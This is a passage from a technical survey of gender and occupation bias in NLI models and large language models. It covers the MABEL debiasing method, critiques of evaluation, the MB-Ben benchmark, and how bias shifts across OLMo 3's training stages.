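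Adesam and Bouma don't need such ratings to detect a difference between pronouns, because the right label is the same for all three. They recommend reporting parity together with the chance-adjusted agreement between the model's labels and the correct ones. To find out whether the errors follow stereotypes, they suggest correlating the model's predictions with statistics on gender and occupation. Each occupation keeps its own percentage, so there is no need to decide whether an accountant belongs in the female, male or neutral group.

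## Using entailment data to reduce bias

A model trained on NLI corpora can learn to treat a gender difference as a contradiction, but developers can also use these corpora to reduce bias. In *MABEL*, He, Xia and colleagues (2022) used SNLI and MultiNLI to retrain BERT, aiming for a general-purpose encoder with weaker gender associations that developers could then fine-tune for any task in the usual way.

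### Entailment pairs and their swapped copies

MABEL uses only entailment pairs with a gendered word in at least one sentence. That leaves 112,700 of SNLI's 190,100 entailment pairs, but just 21,500 of MultiNLI's 130,900. He and colleagues then copied each pair and replaced each gendered word in both sentences with its counterpart. Their list has ten word pairs, including "man" and "woman", "son" and "daughter", and the names John and Mary, along with the plural forms.

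For example, "A woman is slicing bread" entails "A woman is preparing food". A copy of this pair replaces "woman" with "man". BERT turns each of the four sentences into a vector, and training adjusts how close these vectors are to each other. The model doesn't learn to output NLI labels at this stage.

### Three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible, and MABEL combines three of them. The first, the contrastive loss, is small when a premise is closer to its own hypothesis than to the other hypotheses in the same training batch. Let $p_i$ and $h_i$ be the vectors for the premise and hypothesis of pair $i$, let $\hat p_i$ and $\hat h_i$ be those of the swapped copy, and let sim be cosine similarity. For a batch of $m$ pairs,

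$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}^{(i)}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(p_i,h_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(e^{\mathrm{sim}(p_i,h_j)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(p_i,\hat h_j)/\tau}\right)}-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat p_i,\hat h_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat p_i,h_j)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat p_i,\hat h_j)/\tau}\right)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the batch contains the bread pair and one unrelated pair about children on a beach. The premise about the woman has a similarity of 0.8 with "A woman is preparing food", 0.6 with "A man is preparing food" and 0.1 with each of the two beach hypotheses. The first fraction is then $e^{8}/(e^{8}+e^{6}+e^{1}+e^{1})$, or 0.879, which adds 0.13 to the loss. If the premise about the man has a similarity of 0.7 with its own hypothesis, 0.6 with the woman's and 0.1 with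 each of the others, the second fraction is 0.728, which adds 0.32 and brings the total to 0.45.

The second, the alignment loss, penalizes any difference between the similarity of the original pair and that of its copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AL}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\mathrm{sim}(\hat p_i,\hat h_i)-\mathrm{sim}(p_i,h_i)\right)^2$$

The bread pair contributes (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The third loss comes from BERT's original training task. It hides 15 percent of the words and penalizes the model for giving them a low probability, which helps the model retain what it knows about individual words. If the model gives the hidden word "bread" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −log 0.25, or 1.39. The full loss is

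$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}}$$

He et al. set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and $\lambda$ to 0.1. Without the beach pair's own losses, the total loss in the example is 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.39, or about 0.57.

He et al. expected the contrastive loss to bring male and female versions of the same idea closer together. But the loss treats "A man is preparing food" as a wrong match for a sentence about a woman slicing bread, so it also trains the model to distinguish between stated genders, which an NLI model needs to do.

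The formula also works well on pairs with a biased label, such as "A nurse is walking" entails "A woman is walking". The premise has no gendered word, so the gender-swapped copy pairs the same premise with "A man is walking". One half of the loss pulls the premise towards the "woman" hypothesis and the other half pulls it towards the "man" hypothesis. The two halves balance when the premise is equally close to both hypotheses. However, developers who later fine-tune MABEL on SNLI still use the original labels, including any biased ones.

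### Results on the occupation sentences

He and colleagues fine-tuned MABEL and several other debiased models on SNLI, then ran Dev and colleagues' occupation test on them. Sent-Debias projects a gender direction out of the vector for the whole sentence. Context-Debias retrains the encoder so that its internal vectors contain less gender information. FairFil passes the sentence vector through an extra layer trained with a contrastive loss. The last two columns show general accuracy, first on MultiNLI and then averaged over eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

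| Model | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral | T:0.7 | MultiNLI accuracy | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.799 | 0.879 | 0.798 | 84.3% | 81.8 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.793 | 0.911 | 0.788 | 83.9% | 79.4 |
| Context-Debias | 0.858 | 0.906 | 0.857 | 84.6% | 79.4 |
| FairFil | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.845 | 84.8% | 80.9 |
| MABEL | 0.900 | 0.977 | 0.935 | 84.5% | 82.0 |

MABEL cut the share of wrong answers from 12.1 to 2.3 percent, with no visible loss of general accuracy. The scores are averages of three runs, and BERT's Fraction Neutral had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. The rival methods' gains of 0.004 to 0.032 are smaller than that, so they could be noise. Dawkins and colleagues also tried Sent-Debias, which left their Fairness Score unchanged at 0.038.

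General benchmarks may underestimate how much debiasing harms performance if they contain few gendered or stereotypical words. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) compared results on examples that contain such words and found that the usual scores underestimated the effect on every task.

The score for unmodified BERT is also surprisingly high. Dev and colleagues got 0.397, and Dawkins and colleagues 0.384, with BERT models fine-tuned on the same corpus. Sentence order might explain the difference, since the example in the MABEL paper puts the woman first and the nurse second. If the woman was in the premise, neutral would be easier to predict, because SNLI's workers sometimes wrote a "might be true" caption by giving the person a job.

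The choice of model version may also have affected the scores. He et al. saved the version with the best "validation accuracy", a term they also use for accuracy on the occupation test. If they selected versions by that test, all their scores would be too high. The table is therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often each would make a mistake.

### How much comes from entailment training alone

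MABEL might do well only because it was trained on NLI data before fine-tuning. To check this, He and colleagues tested supervised SimCSE, an existing method that trains an encoder on entailment pairs with a contrastive loss but doesn't swap genders.

| Model | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral | T:0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.799 | 0.879 | 0.798 |
| Supervised SimCSE | 0.830 | 0.951 | 0.839 |
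| MABEL (version used for this comparison) | 0.917 | 0.983 | 0.968 |

He and colleagues emphasize that MABEL beats SimCSE on every score. SimCSE still achieves about 70 percent of MABEL's gain over BERT in Fraction Neutral, but only about a quarter of the gain in Net Neutral. Entailment training seems to turn many wrong answers into narrowly neutral ones, while the steps aimed at gender mostly make the model more confident in those neutral answers.

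The team also removed one loss at a time. Fraction Neutral fell from 0.983 to 0.884 without the contrastive loss and to 0.890 without the alignment loss. The second drop is hard to reconcile with SimCSE's score of 0.951, since SimCSE has no alignment loss either. The alignment loss also has a tiny weight and contributed only 0.0005 to the total of 0.56 in the bread example. Variation between training runs may account for some of the drop.

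Entailment pairs worked best, but they weren't essential. Fraction Neutral was 0.945 when He and colleagues trained on SNLI's neutral pairs and 0.938 when they used pairs of equivalent questions from the website Quora. With contradiction pairs it was 0.723, which is worse than unmodified BERT. This makes sense because the method then pulls conflicting sentences together and destroys information an NLI model needs. The published results for MultiNLI's entailment pairs must contain an error, since T:0.5 is 0.971 and Fraction Neutral is 0.927, but T:0.5 can't exceed Fraction Neutral.

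### Entailment models and similarity models

In *Logic Against Bias*, Luo and Glass (2023) claim that learning textual entailment reduces stereotypes even without debiasing. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa to classify MultiNLI sentence pairs and compared them with encoders that judge how similar two sentences are.

In Luo and Glass's profession test, a model reads a sentence such as "The person is a nurse" and chooses between a female role, such as "aunt", and a male one, such as "uncle". The test covers 65 professions and 71 pairs of roles. A similarity model chooses the option closest to the sentence. Luo and Glass scored the entailment models both by the probabilities of the labels and by the labels themselves, ranking entailment above neutral and neutral above contradiction.

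If a model chooses the male role in $b$ percent of cases, its fairness is

$$F=100\times\frac{\min(b,\,100-b)}{50}$$

An even split gives a fairness of 100 percent, but so would choosing at random, so Luo and Glass added a test of gender recognition. The model must decide whether "The person is an aunt" goes with "The person is feminine" or "The person is masculine". They multiply the fairness and recognition scores. A model that chooses the male role 80 percent of the time has a fairness of 40 percent, and if it recognizes 90 percent of the gendered words, its combined score is 36 percent.

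| Model | Gender recognition | Profession fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained only | 64.1% | 91.3% | 58.5% |
| BERT, supervised SimCSE | 97.2% | 30.5% | 29.7% |
| BERT, entailment (probabilities) | 100.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| BERT, entailment (labels) | 75.0% | 98.4% | 73.8% |
| RoBERTa, pretrained only | 57.0% | 72.7% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa, supervised SimCSE | 99.3% | 42.9% | 42.6% |
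| RoBERTa, entailment (probabilities) | 99.3% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| RoBERTa, entailment (labels) | 88.7% | 95.8% | 85.0% |
| DeBERTa, pretrained only | 53.5% | 73.5% | 39.6% |
| DeBERTa, entailment (probabilities) | 100.0% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa, entailment (labels) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.1% |

Every entailment model has a higher combined score than every similarity model. According to Luo and Glass, similarity models pick up stereotypes from their training text because they give similar vectors to sentences that tend to occur together, whereas entailment models learn whether one sentence follows from another. The advantage was much smaller in a parallel test with 40 emotion words, where RoBERTa's fairness was 76.7 percent with supervised SimCSE and 79.2 percent with entailment probabilities.

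Some of the apparent fairness also comes from the coarse scoring. When Luo and Glass used labels instead of probabilities, BERT's gender recognition fell from 100 to 75 percent. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, BERT gave "masculine" and "feminine" the same label for half of the gendered words, such as "aunt". The same kind of tie on a word like "nurse" makes a model look fair.

Supervised SimCSE also learns from entailment pairs, but it has the lowest profession fairness in the table. Entailment data alone evidently doesn't remove stereotypes if the model uses it to learn similarity. In He and colleagues' experiment, SimCSE did well only after they had fine-tuned it to choose among the three NLI labels.

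Luo and Glass measured whether a model favors one gender, so their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Dev and colleagues, whose RoBERTa model labeled only 0.2 percent of the occupation-gender pairs neutral after training on MultiNLI. A model that labeled both "the nurse is an aunt" and "the nurse is an uncle" as entailed would count as perfectly fair on Luo and Glass's test.

The sentences also differ. "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel" describe the same event, so the model has to determine whether the accountant is the man. "The person is a nurse" and "The person is an aunt" make separate claims about one person, and it's easier to see that neither implies nor rules out the other. Entailment models can therefore be less biased than similarity models and still fail on the occupation-gender pairs.

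### Does debiasing survive fine-tuning?

MABEL changes an encoder before fine-tuning, so it is useful only if the change lasts through fine-tuning. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko and colleagues tested whether intrinsic scores predict bias after fine-tuning. They compared three intrinsic measures with the difference in Fraction Neutral between male and female sentences, across their seven encoders and the 21 debiased versions.

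| Intrinsic measure | Correlation, measured before fine-tuning | Correlation, measured after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet score | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| AULA | 0.30 | 0.17 |

These are Kendall rank correlations, which compare how two measures order each pair of models. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.30 means that the two measures order 65 percent of the pairs the same way, and one of 0.05 means that they do so for 52.5 percent, barely more than by chance. Only the 0.30 was statistically significant. All three correlations were lower when intrinsic scores were measured after fine-tuning, even though the encoder has by then absorbed the biases in the NLI data.

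The choice of test can change whether a method appears to reduce bias. He et al. found that Context-Debias slightly improved BERT's Fraction Neutral. Kaneko et al. applied the same method to the same version of BERT and found that it lowered all the intrinsic scores but widened the gap between male and female sentences on the NLI test. Both results can be true, because a model can answer neutral more often overall while improving more for one gender than for the other. The two teams also fine-tuned on different corpora.

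MABEL shows the opposite mismatch. It did best on the occupation sentences, but its average bias on SEAT, a popular intrinsic test of associations between sentence vectors, was 0.499, compared with 0.354 for BERT. A developer who relied on SEAT would have rejected MABEL. He and colleagues consider SEAT unreliable and report the result only in an appendix.

The adapters that Lauscher and colleagues trained on gender-swapped text give more direct evidence about fine-tuning. Each of BERT's twelve layers gets one adapter, a small network that computes

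$$\mathrm{Adapter}(h,r)=U\,g(Dh)+r$$

Here $h$ is the layer's vector of 768 numbers. The matrix $D$ compresses it to 48 numbers, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $U$ expands the result back to 768. The term $r$ adds back the output of an earlier step in the same layer. The adapters have 12 × 2 × 768 × 48 = 884,736 weights, less than 1 percent of BERT's 110 million. Debiasing changes only these weights, so developers can remove the adapters or combine them with others. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods, includes a ready-made version.

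Freezing these adapters while training separate ones on NLI raised Fraction Neutral to 0.557 and Net Neutral from 0.173 to 0.504. He and colleagues swap the two scores when citing them, giving 0.504 for Fraction Neutral and 0.557 for Net Neutral.

The adapters' score of 0.557 isn't comparable with MABEL's 0.977. Lauscher and colleagues reversed the usual order, putting the woman in the premise and the physician in the hypothesis. They also fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and models fine-tuned on it gave very few neutral answers in other experiments too. MABEL's improvement survived full fine-tuning, but that was on SNLI. MABEL's debiasing stage had already used many SNLI sentences, so fine-tuning may have had less to change. Measuring MABEL's occupation score after fine-tuning on MultiNLI would show whether it also resists the forgetting that Lauscher and colleagues found.

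Researchers disagree about how general this forgetting is. Xisen Jin and colleagues argued in 2021 that the effects of debiasing carry over to fine-tuned models, but Kaneko and colleagues object that the 2021 evaluation covered only one encoder and two datasets. For prompted models, *Bias after Prompting* reports that the direction of gender bias in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed the same whether or not the prompt included examples, though it tested pronouns rather than NLI.

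### When more neutral answers are a false success

A debiasing method can raise Fraction Neutral by making a model answer neutral too often. The test by Anantaprayoon and colleagues considers all three labels, but it doesn't detect this problem either, because a model that always answers neutral gets a perfect bias score of 0.

General accuracy is enough to detect a model that always answers neutral, since it would get only about a third of SNLI right. It is a weak check on a model that wrongly answers neutral only on certain kinds of pairs. If 2 percent of the test pairs depended on a conflict between stated genders, a model that answered neutral to all of them would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be mistaken for the normal drop from debiasing.

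MABEL could make it harder for an NLI model to tell "man" from "woman", as it needs to do. When He and colleagues plotted MABEL's sentence vectors, the two words had moved closer together, which they considered a good sign. The contrastive loss and the contradictions in SNLI should both help the model keep the words distinct, but He and colleagues didn't check this with Dev and colleagues' test of stated genders. Their accuracy figures also come from MultiNLI, not from the SNLI models used in the occupation test.

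Results on WinoBias are evidence that MABEL weakened occupational stereotypes and didn't only make the model cautious. WinoBias is a coreference test in which a model links a pronoun to one of two occupations, so it can't improve its score by answering neutral. On the harder sentences, MABEL raised the score on anti-stereotypical cases from 54.0 to 61.2 and lowered it on pro-stereotypical ones from 86.6 to 84.9, which narrowed the gap from about 33 points to 24.

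The most direct control keeps the occupation fixed and changes only whether the premise states the person's gender. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) uses templates of this kind. A similar template could pair the premise "Taylor is a carpenter, working late" with the hypothesis "He might be working". Taylor could be a woman, so the right label is neutral. If the premise is instead "Taylor is a carpenter. He is working late", the right label is entailment. A model that no longer associates carpenters with men should label both pairs correctly, while one that predicts neutral too often will get the second wrong.

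Methods for large language models can produce a similar false success. Lin and colleagues tested a rival method, IG², on pronouns in sentences about occupations. It reduced the gender gap in Llama 3.2 almost to zero, but the model assigned much more probability to other words, which they interpret as severe damage to its language ability. They also compared their own method with 50 interventions on randomly chosen parts of the model. Their targeted changes generally reduced stereotypes more than the random ones and preserved more of the model's ability to choose sensible words, although for stereotypes about professions the random changes preserved that ability slightly better.

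## Large language models on occupation and gender

In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Zhouhao Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, to label NLI pairs. They modeled their occupation-gender pairs on NLI-CoAL, the test by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, and every hypothesis in these pairs described a man.

| Occupation in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
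|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

GPT-5.1 hardly ever answered "neutral". It answered "entailment" 23 percentage points more often for male occupations and "contradiction" 23 percentage points more often for female ones. A general tendency to treat people as men can't explain this difference.

GPT-5.1's error rate is less clear. Pairs like those in NLI-CoAL should all be neutral, which would make 93.7 percent of its answers wrong. But the same table divides the correct labels equally among entailment, neutral and contradiction, which is possible only if many of the premises stated a gender. This equal split fits GPT-5.1's answers better. If every pair were neutral, GPT-5.1 would have answered more than a third of the time that someone in a typically male job was not a man, which is hard to explain as a stereotype.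 If a third of the pairs were real contradictions, a competent model would answer "contradiction" about as often as GPT-5.1 did, at 34.8 percent.

Suppose that the labels were balanced and that GPT-5.1 made no mistakes when the premise stated a gender. For male occupations, its entailment answers then exceed the correct third by 25.6 percentage points and its contradiction answers by 1.5. Dividing these excesses by 33.3, the percentage of pairs whose premise left gender unspecified, implies that GPT-5.1 would have answered entailment to 77 percent of those pairs, contradiction to 4 percent and neutral to 19 percent. For female occupations, the same calculation gives 8, 73 and 19 percent. GPT-5.1 would have followed the stereotype on about three quarters of the pairs with unspecified gender. Under either interpretation, it answered neutral to at most 19 percent of the pairs for which neutral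 was correct.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. In one example, the premise describes a nanny who makes a face "as she sits in front of a pizza", and the hypothesis describes a man. Sun and colleagues say the correct answer is neutral because the premise doesn't specify gender, but "she" most likely refers to the nanny, so contradiction is a reasonable answer.

The much smaller Llama 3.1 answered neutral far more often in Lin and colleagues' test, but that test may have covered only one occupation.

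### Five cues that favor entailment

The paper's main test, MB-Ben (Multi-Bias Benchmark), combines the occupation cue with four others that made GPT-5.1 favor entailment. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of each of these four on MultiNLI pairs split equally among the three labels, so an unaffected model would give each label a third of the time.

| Cue | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
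|---|---|---|---|
| The two sentences share more than 80 percent of their words | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| The two sentences are very similar in meaning | 40.7% | 24.0% | 35.2% |
| Either sentence has a speculative word, such as "might" | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |
| The hypothesis is more than five words shorter | 39.4% | 25.2% | 35.4% |

These effects are much weaker than that of occupation, although the sentences are also different. MB-Ben puts all five cues into every example. It combines a unisex name, one of the 87 stereotypically male occupations from NLI-CoAL, a speculative word and a pair of verb phrases written by GPT-4o. A shortened example shows how the neutral label depends on one pronoun:

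| Premise | Hypothesis | Label in MB-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan is a plumber. He builds furniture using recycled wood. | He might build furniture. | entailment |
| Morgan is a plumber, building furniture using recycled wood. | He might build furniture. | neutral |

The contradictions come from a conflict between the verb phrases. In one, a trader called Avery will organize holiday meals only if 30 food boxes arrive in time. Only 11 arrive, and the hypothesis is that he perhaps organized the meals after 30 boxes had been delivered. There are 6,000 examples, a third for each label. A second version, also with 6,000 examples, gives each example three of the five cues, chosen at random.

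The table shows the accuracy of four models when they answer directly and when they first reason at length.

| Model | Three cues, direct | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, direct | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

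For comparison, Qwen3 scored 86.3 percent on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps too little to justify using it. The five-cue results support this, with a largest gain of 2.3 points, but GPT-5.1 gained 17.2 points with three cues. All four models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Does "he" mean Morgan?

Accuracy on MB-Ben reflects both gender bias and other errors. A model whose only mistake was always taking "he" to mean Morgan would get every neutral example wrong and score 66.7 percent. All four models scored lower than that with five cues, so they must also have made mistakes on examples that state the person's gender, where the errors can't come from guessing a gender. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 must have gotten at least 14 percent of these examples wrong, and Claude Opus 4.7 at least 5 percent.

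The comparison between three and five cues is also hard to interpret. Every five-cue example includes the gender cue, but only 60 percent of the three-cue examples do, if every set of three was equally likely. Accuracy may therefore fall because more answers depend on gender, not because the cues reinforce one another.

The neutral label is open to dispute. In "He might build furniture," "he" could refer only to Morgan, and the sentence doesn't assert that Morgan is a man. A cooperative reader will therefore consider only whether Morgan might build furniture, which the premise supports. One could reply that the sentence is true of Morgan only if Morgan is a man, and plumbers can be women. Both readings seem defensible to me as ordinary English, but the first makes entailment a reasonable answer even for a model with no stereotype about plumbers.

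MB-Ben uses only "he", so it can't distinguish a model that simply links the pronoun to the only person available from one that relies on the stereotype that plumbers are men. Adding a version of each example with "she" would help, because the first model should accept "She might build furniture" as readily as the version with "he", while the second should reject it.

Other labels are doubtful for reasons unrelated to gender. The speculative words include "must", and "He must build furniture" can mean that he has to, which doesn't follow from a premise that Morgan builds furniture. Three members of the team checked the verb phrases, but the team doesn't report labels from independent annotators.

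### Calibration and other remedies

Sun and colleagues also tried four existing methods for reducing bias in language models. Two are forms of calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for one label. Domain-context calibration measures that preference on random words from the test data, and batch calibration estimates it from the model's average scores over many examples. UniBias finds biased components inside the model and switches them off. Causal-guided active learning finds examples that mislead the model, derives descriptions of its biases from them, and uses the examples and descriptions to correct the model.

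The table shows accuracy with five cues. In the last three columns, the prompt also included three solved examples from MultiNLI.

| Method | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 (27B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3, with examples | Gemma 3, with examples | Llama 3.1, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 46.7% | 34.2% | 56.9% | 59.6% | 39.7% |
| Domain-context calibration | 53.6% | 46.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% | 59.4% | 45.3% |
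| Batch calibration | 53.9% | 47.0% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| UniBias | 53.4% | 46.5% | 38.2% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 42.4% |
| Causal-guided active learning | 54.8% | 52.2% | 38.4% | 57.4% | 59.4% | 46.4% |

On its own, Llama 3.1 did about as well as a model that always answers entailment. Batch calibration added about 8 points but barely helped the larger models. The solved examples raised Gemma 3's accuracy by 13 points, more than any of the four methods did, even though they were unrelated to occupations.

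Calibration can make neutral more likely for every pair, but the model has to answer neutral when the premise doesn't specify Morgan's gender and entailment when it uses "he". Because calibration applies the same correction to both premises, it can't teach the model to distinguish them.

### More women in OLMo 3's stories

MB-Ben tests finished models, so it can't show when in training a bias appears. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied this with OLMo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They compared four versions of the model with 7 billion parameters:

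1. The base model has learned only to predict text.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two responses.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt didn't state a gender but included the instruction to "fill in any missing details", with gender as one of the examples. This produced 9,600 stories. Another language model, Flan-T5, then labeled each story's main character as male, female or neither.

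Gadhia and colleagues analyzed the labels with a logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability that the character is a woman, her odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the regression adds up the influences on the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_0+\alpha_{\text{stage}}+\alpha_{\text{occupation}}+\alpha_{\text{education}}+\alpha_{\text{temperature}}$$

Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that influence multiplies the odds. The odds ratio for a character being a woman was 2.31 after SFT, 2.77 after DPO and 3.14 after RLVR. Each figure is relative to the base model, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. If the base model made half of its characters women, the model after RLVR would make about 76 percent of them women.

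Occupation had a far larger effect. The next table combines the published odds ratios with an invented starting point, in which 60 percent of the base model's artists are women.

| Occupation | Odds ratio compared with artist | Women, base model | Women, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 7.40 | 92% | 97% |
| Doctor | 1.10 | 62% | 84% |
| Engineer | 0.23 | 26% | 52% |
| Mechanic | 0.016 | 2% | 7% |
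| Carpenter | 0.006 | 1% | 3% |

Post-training can thus make half of the engineers women while almost all carpenters remain men. This calculation, like the regression, assumes that post-training multiplies the odds of a female character by the same factor in every occupation, so the odds ratios alone can't prove that the stereotypes survived. The separate rates for each occupation are better evidence, because male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters.

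The increase from one stage to the next is less certain than the overall increase. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 1.72 to 3.11 for SFT, 1.65 to 4.65 for DPO and 2.14 to 4.62 for RLVR, and they overlap heavily. The base model also had a different prompt, because it can only continue a text, not follow instructions, so some of the increase between the base model and SFT could come from the prompt's wording.

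### Why there is no single male default

Several earlier experiments found that NLI models favor "man" whatever the occupation. In OLMo 3's stories, by contrast, women appeared more often than their share of the US workforce would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten language models each write 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Women were at least 80 percent of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. But when the occupations were ranked by the share of main characters who were men, all ten models' rankings matched people's stereotypes more closely than labor statistics. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.57 with the stereotypes and 0.54 with the statistics.

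The preference can reverse within a single model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both wrote mostly about women in that experiment. *ProText* tested the same two models on rewriting existing texts. When a text mentioned someone like a "healthcare worker" without a pronoun, the models added "he" more often than "she". For nurses and doctors, the added pronouns followed the stereotypes.

A model's overall preference for one gender thus varies with the task and the training stage. The differences between occupations are more stable, and they match gender stereotypes in all of these experiments.

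Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, an older model without post-training, wrote about men in 82 percent of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in its size and training text. OLMo 3 provides a closer comparison. Its base model already produced a higher share of women than labor statistics show for nearly all of 84 candidate occupations, so at least in OLMo 3, post-training strengthened an existing tendency.

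These stories do not show how OLMo 3 would label an occupation-gender pair, because a story, unlike an NLI test, has no neutral answer. Only the gender proportions across many stories can be biased, and researchers must choose whether to compare them with the workforce, an even split or something else.

A forced choice also rules out a neutral answer. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) gave five OpenAI models sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and allowed only "male" or "female" as an answer. The models' probabilities were closer to US labor statistics than to an even split, which Bas treats as unbiased. But following the statistics is the sensible way to guess when a model has to pick a gender, and the same model might have answered neutral if that had been an option.

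### When an NLI model labels the training text

Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words in the fine-tuning data to find out whether it explained the surplus of women. Female words such as "she" and "mother" occurred 2,412,130 times and male ones 2,239,724 times. They consider this 7.7 percent difference too small to explain the change in the stories.

The researchers also used an NLI model to determine which gender the data associates with each occupation. The premise was a passage that mentions the occupation. For nurses, for example, the hypotheses were that the nurse "in the sample text is male", "is female" or "is none", and the researchers chose the label with the highest entailment score. By this measure, most occupations were predominantly male in the data, with exceptions such as secretarial and caregiving jobs.

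The classifier comes from Moritz Laurer and colleagues. In *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (2023), they proposed that small models like BERT can sort texts into categories they weren't trained on, since any category can be written as a hypothesis. According to Hugging Face's *bge m3 zeroshot v2.0*, a page describing one of the later models in this series, these models choose only between "entailment" and "not entailment", with no separate neutral label. But Gadhia and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

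This use of NLI is risky because it relies on the same inference that the occupation-gender pairs test. If a passage mentions a nurse without giving a gender, the classifier should choose "none". But "The nurse in the sample text is none" is unnatural English, and a model may score it lower than "The nurse in the sample text is female".

For example, suppose the classifier labels every stated gender correctly but assigns the stereotypical gender to half of the passages that don't state one.

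| Occupation | Passages about women | Passages about men | Gender not stated | True share of women | Share the audit would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100 | 20 | 880 | 83% | 96% |
| Engineer | 20 | 60 | 920 | 25% | 4% |

The audit would attribute the classifier's stereotypes to the training data. A classifier that favored "male" for every occupation would cause a different error. If it labeled half of the passages that don't state a gender as male, the share of women among the nurses would fall to 18 percent. The finding that most occupations are predominantly male in OLMo 3's data could partly reflect such a preference.

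Gadhia and colleagues report no validation of this NLI classifier. They checked Flan-T5, which labeled the stories, on 9,600 other stories whose prompts specified a gender. It gave the specified gender for 90.5 percent, the other gender for 5.5 percent and neither for 4.0 percent. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the NLI classifier, which is a different model and had to label passages that often don't state a gender.

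The best check would be to label a few hundred passages by hand, including many with no stated gender, and report the classifier's errors for each occupation. An easier check would be to replace "nurse" with "engineer" in passages that don't state a gender and count how often the label changes. A classifier with newer training data wouldn't necessarily help, since Proebsting and Poliak found gender stereotypes in NLI data written by language models too.

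Another gap is that the audit ran the classifier only on the users' messages, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the responses. The word counts don't depend on the classifier, so they remain the stronger evidence that the data has no large surplus of women.

### Gender and occupation inside the models

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gender direction in four open models from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", then measures how far the vectors of 470 first names lie along it. In Llama 3.1, that distance alone predicted the usual gender of a name with 75.2 percent accuracy, almost as well as the full vector (75.5 percent).

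Next, An and colleagues put each name into a sentence with an occupation and measured the name's vector before and after the occupation. Stereotypically female jobs moved the name towards the female end, and stereotypically male jobs towards the male end. The models' answers about whether the person was male or female changed in the same way. The effect was largest for names that both men and women use. This fits GPT-5.1's difficulties with MB-Ben, though the models in the study were much smaller.

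The internal measure predicted biased decisions less reliably. In another test, An and colleagues asked the models to name a person's occupation from a biography, changing only the first name. Llama 3.1 recognized pastors more often with male names and dietitians more often with female ones. Across 28 occupations, the internal measure correlated with this bias at 0.61 for Llama 3.1 and 0.76 for Mistral. But it failed to detect the bias for some occupations, including nurse, and wrongly indicated one for others, including accountant.

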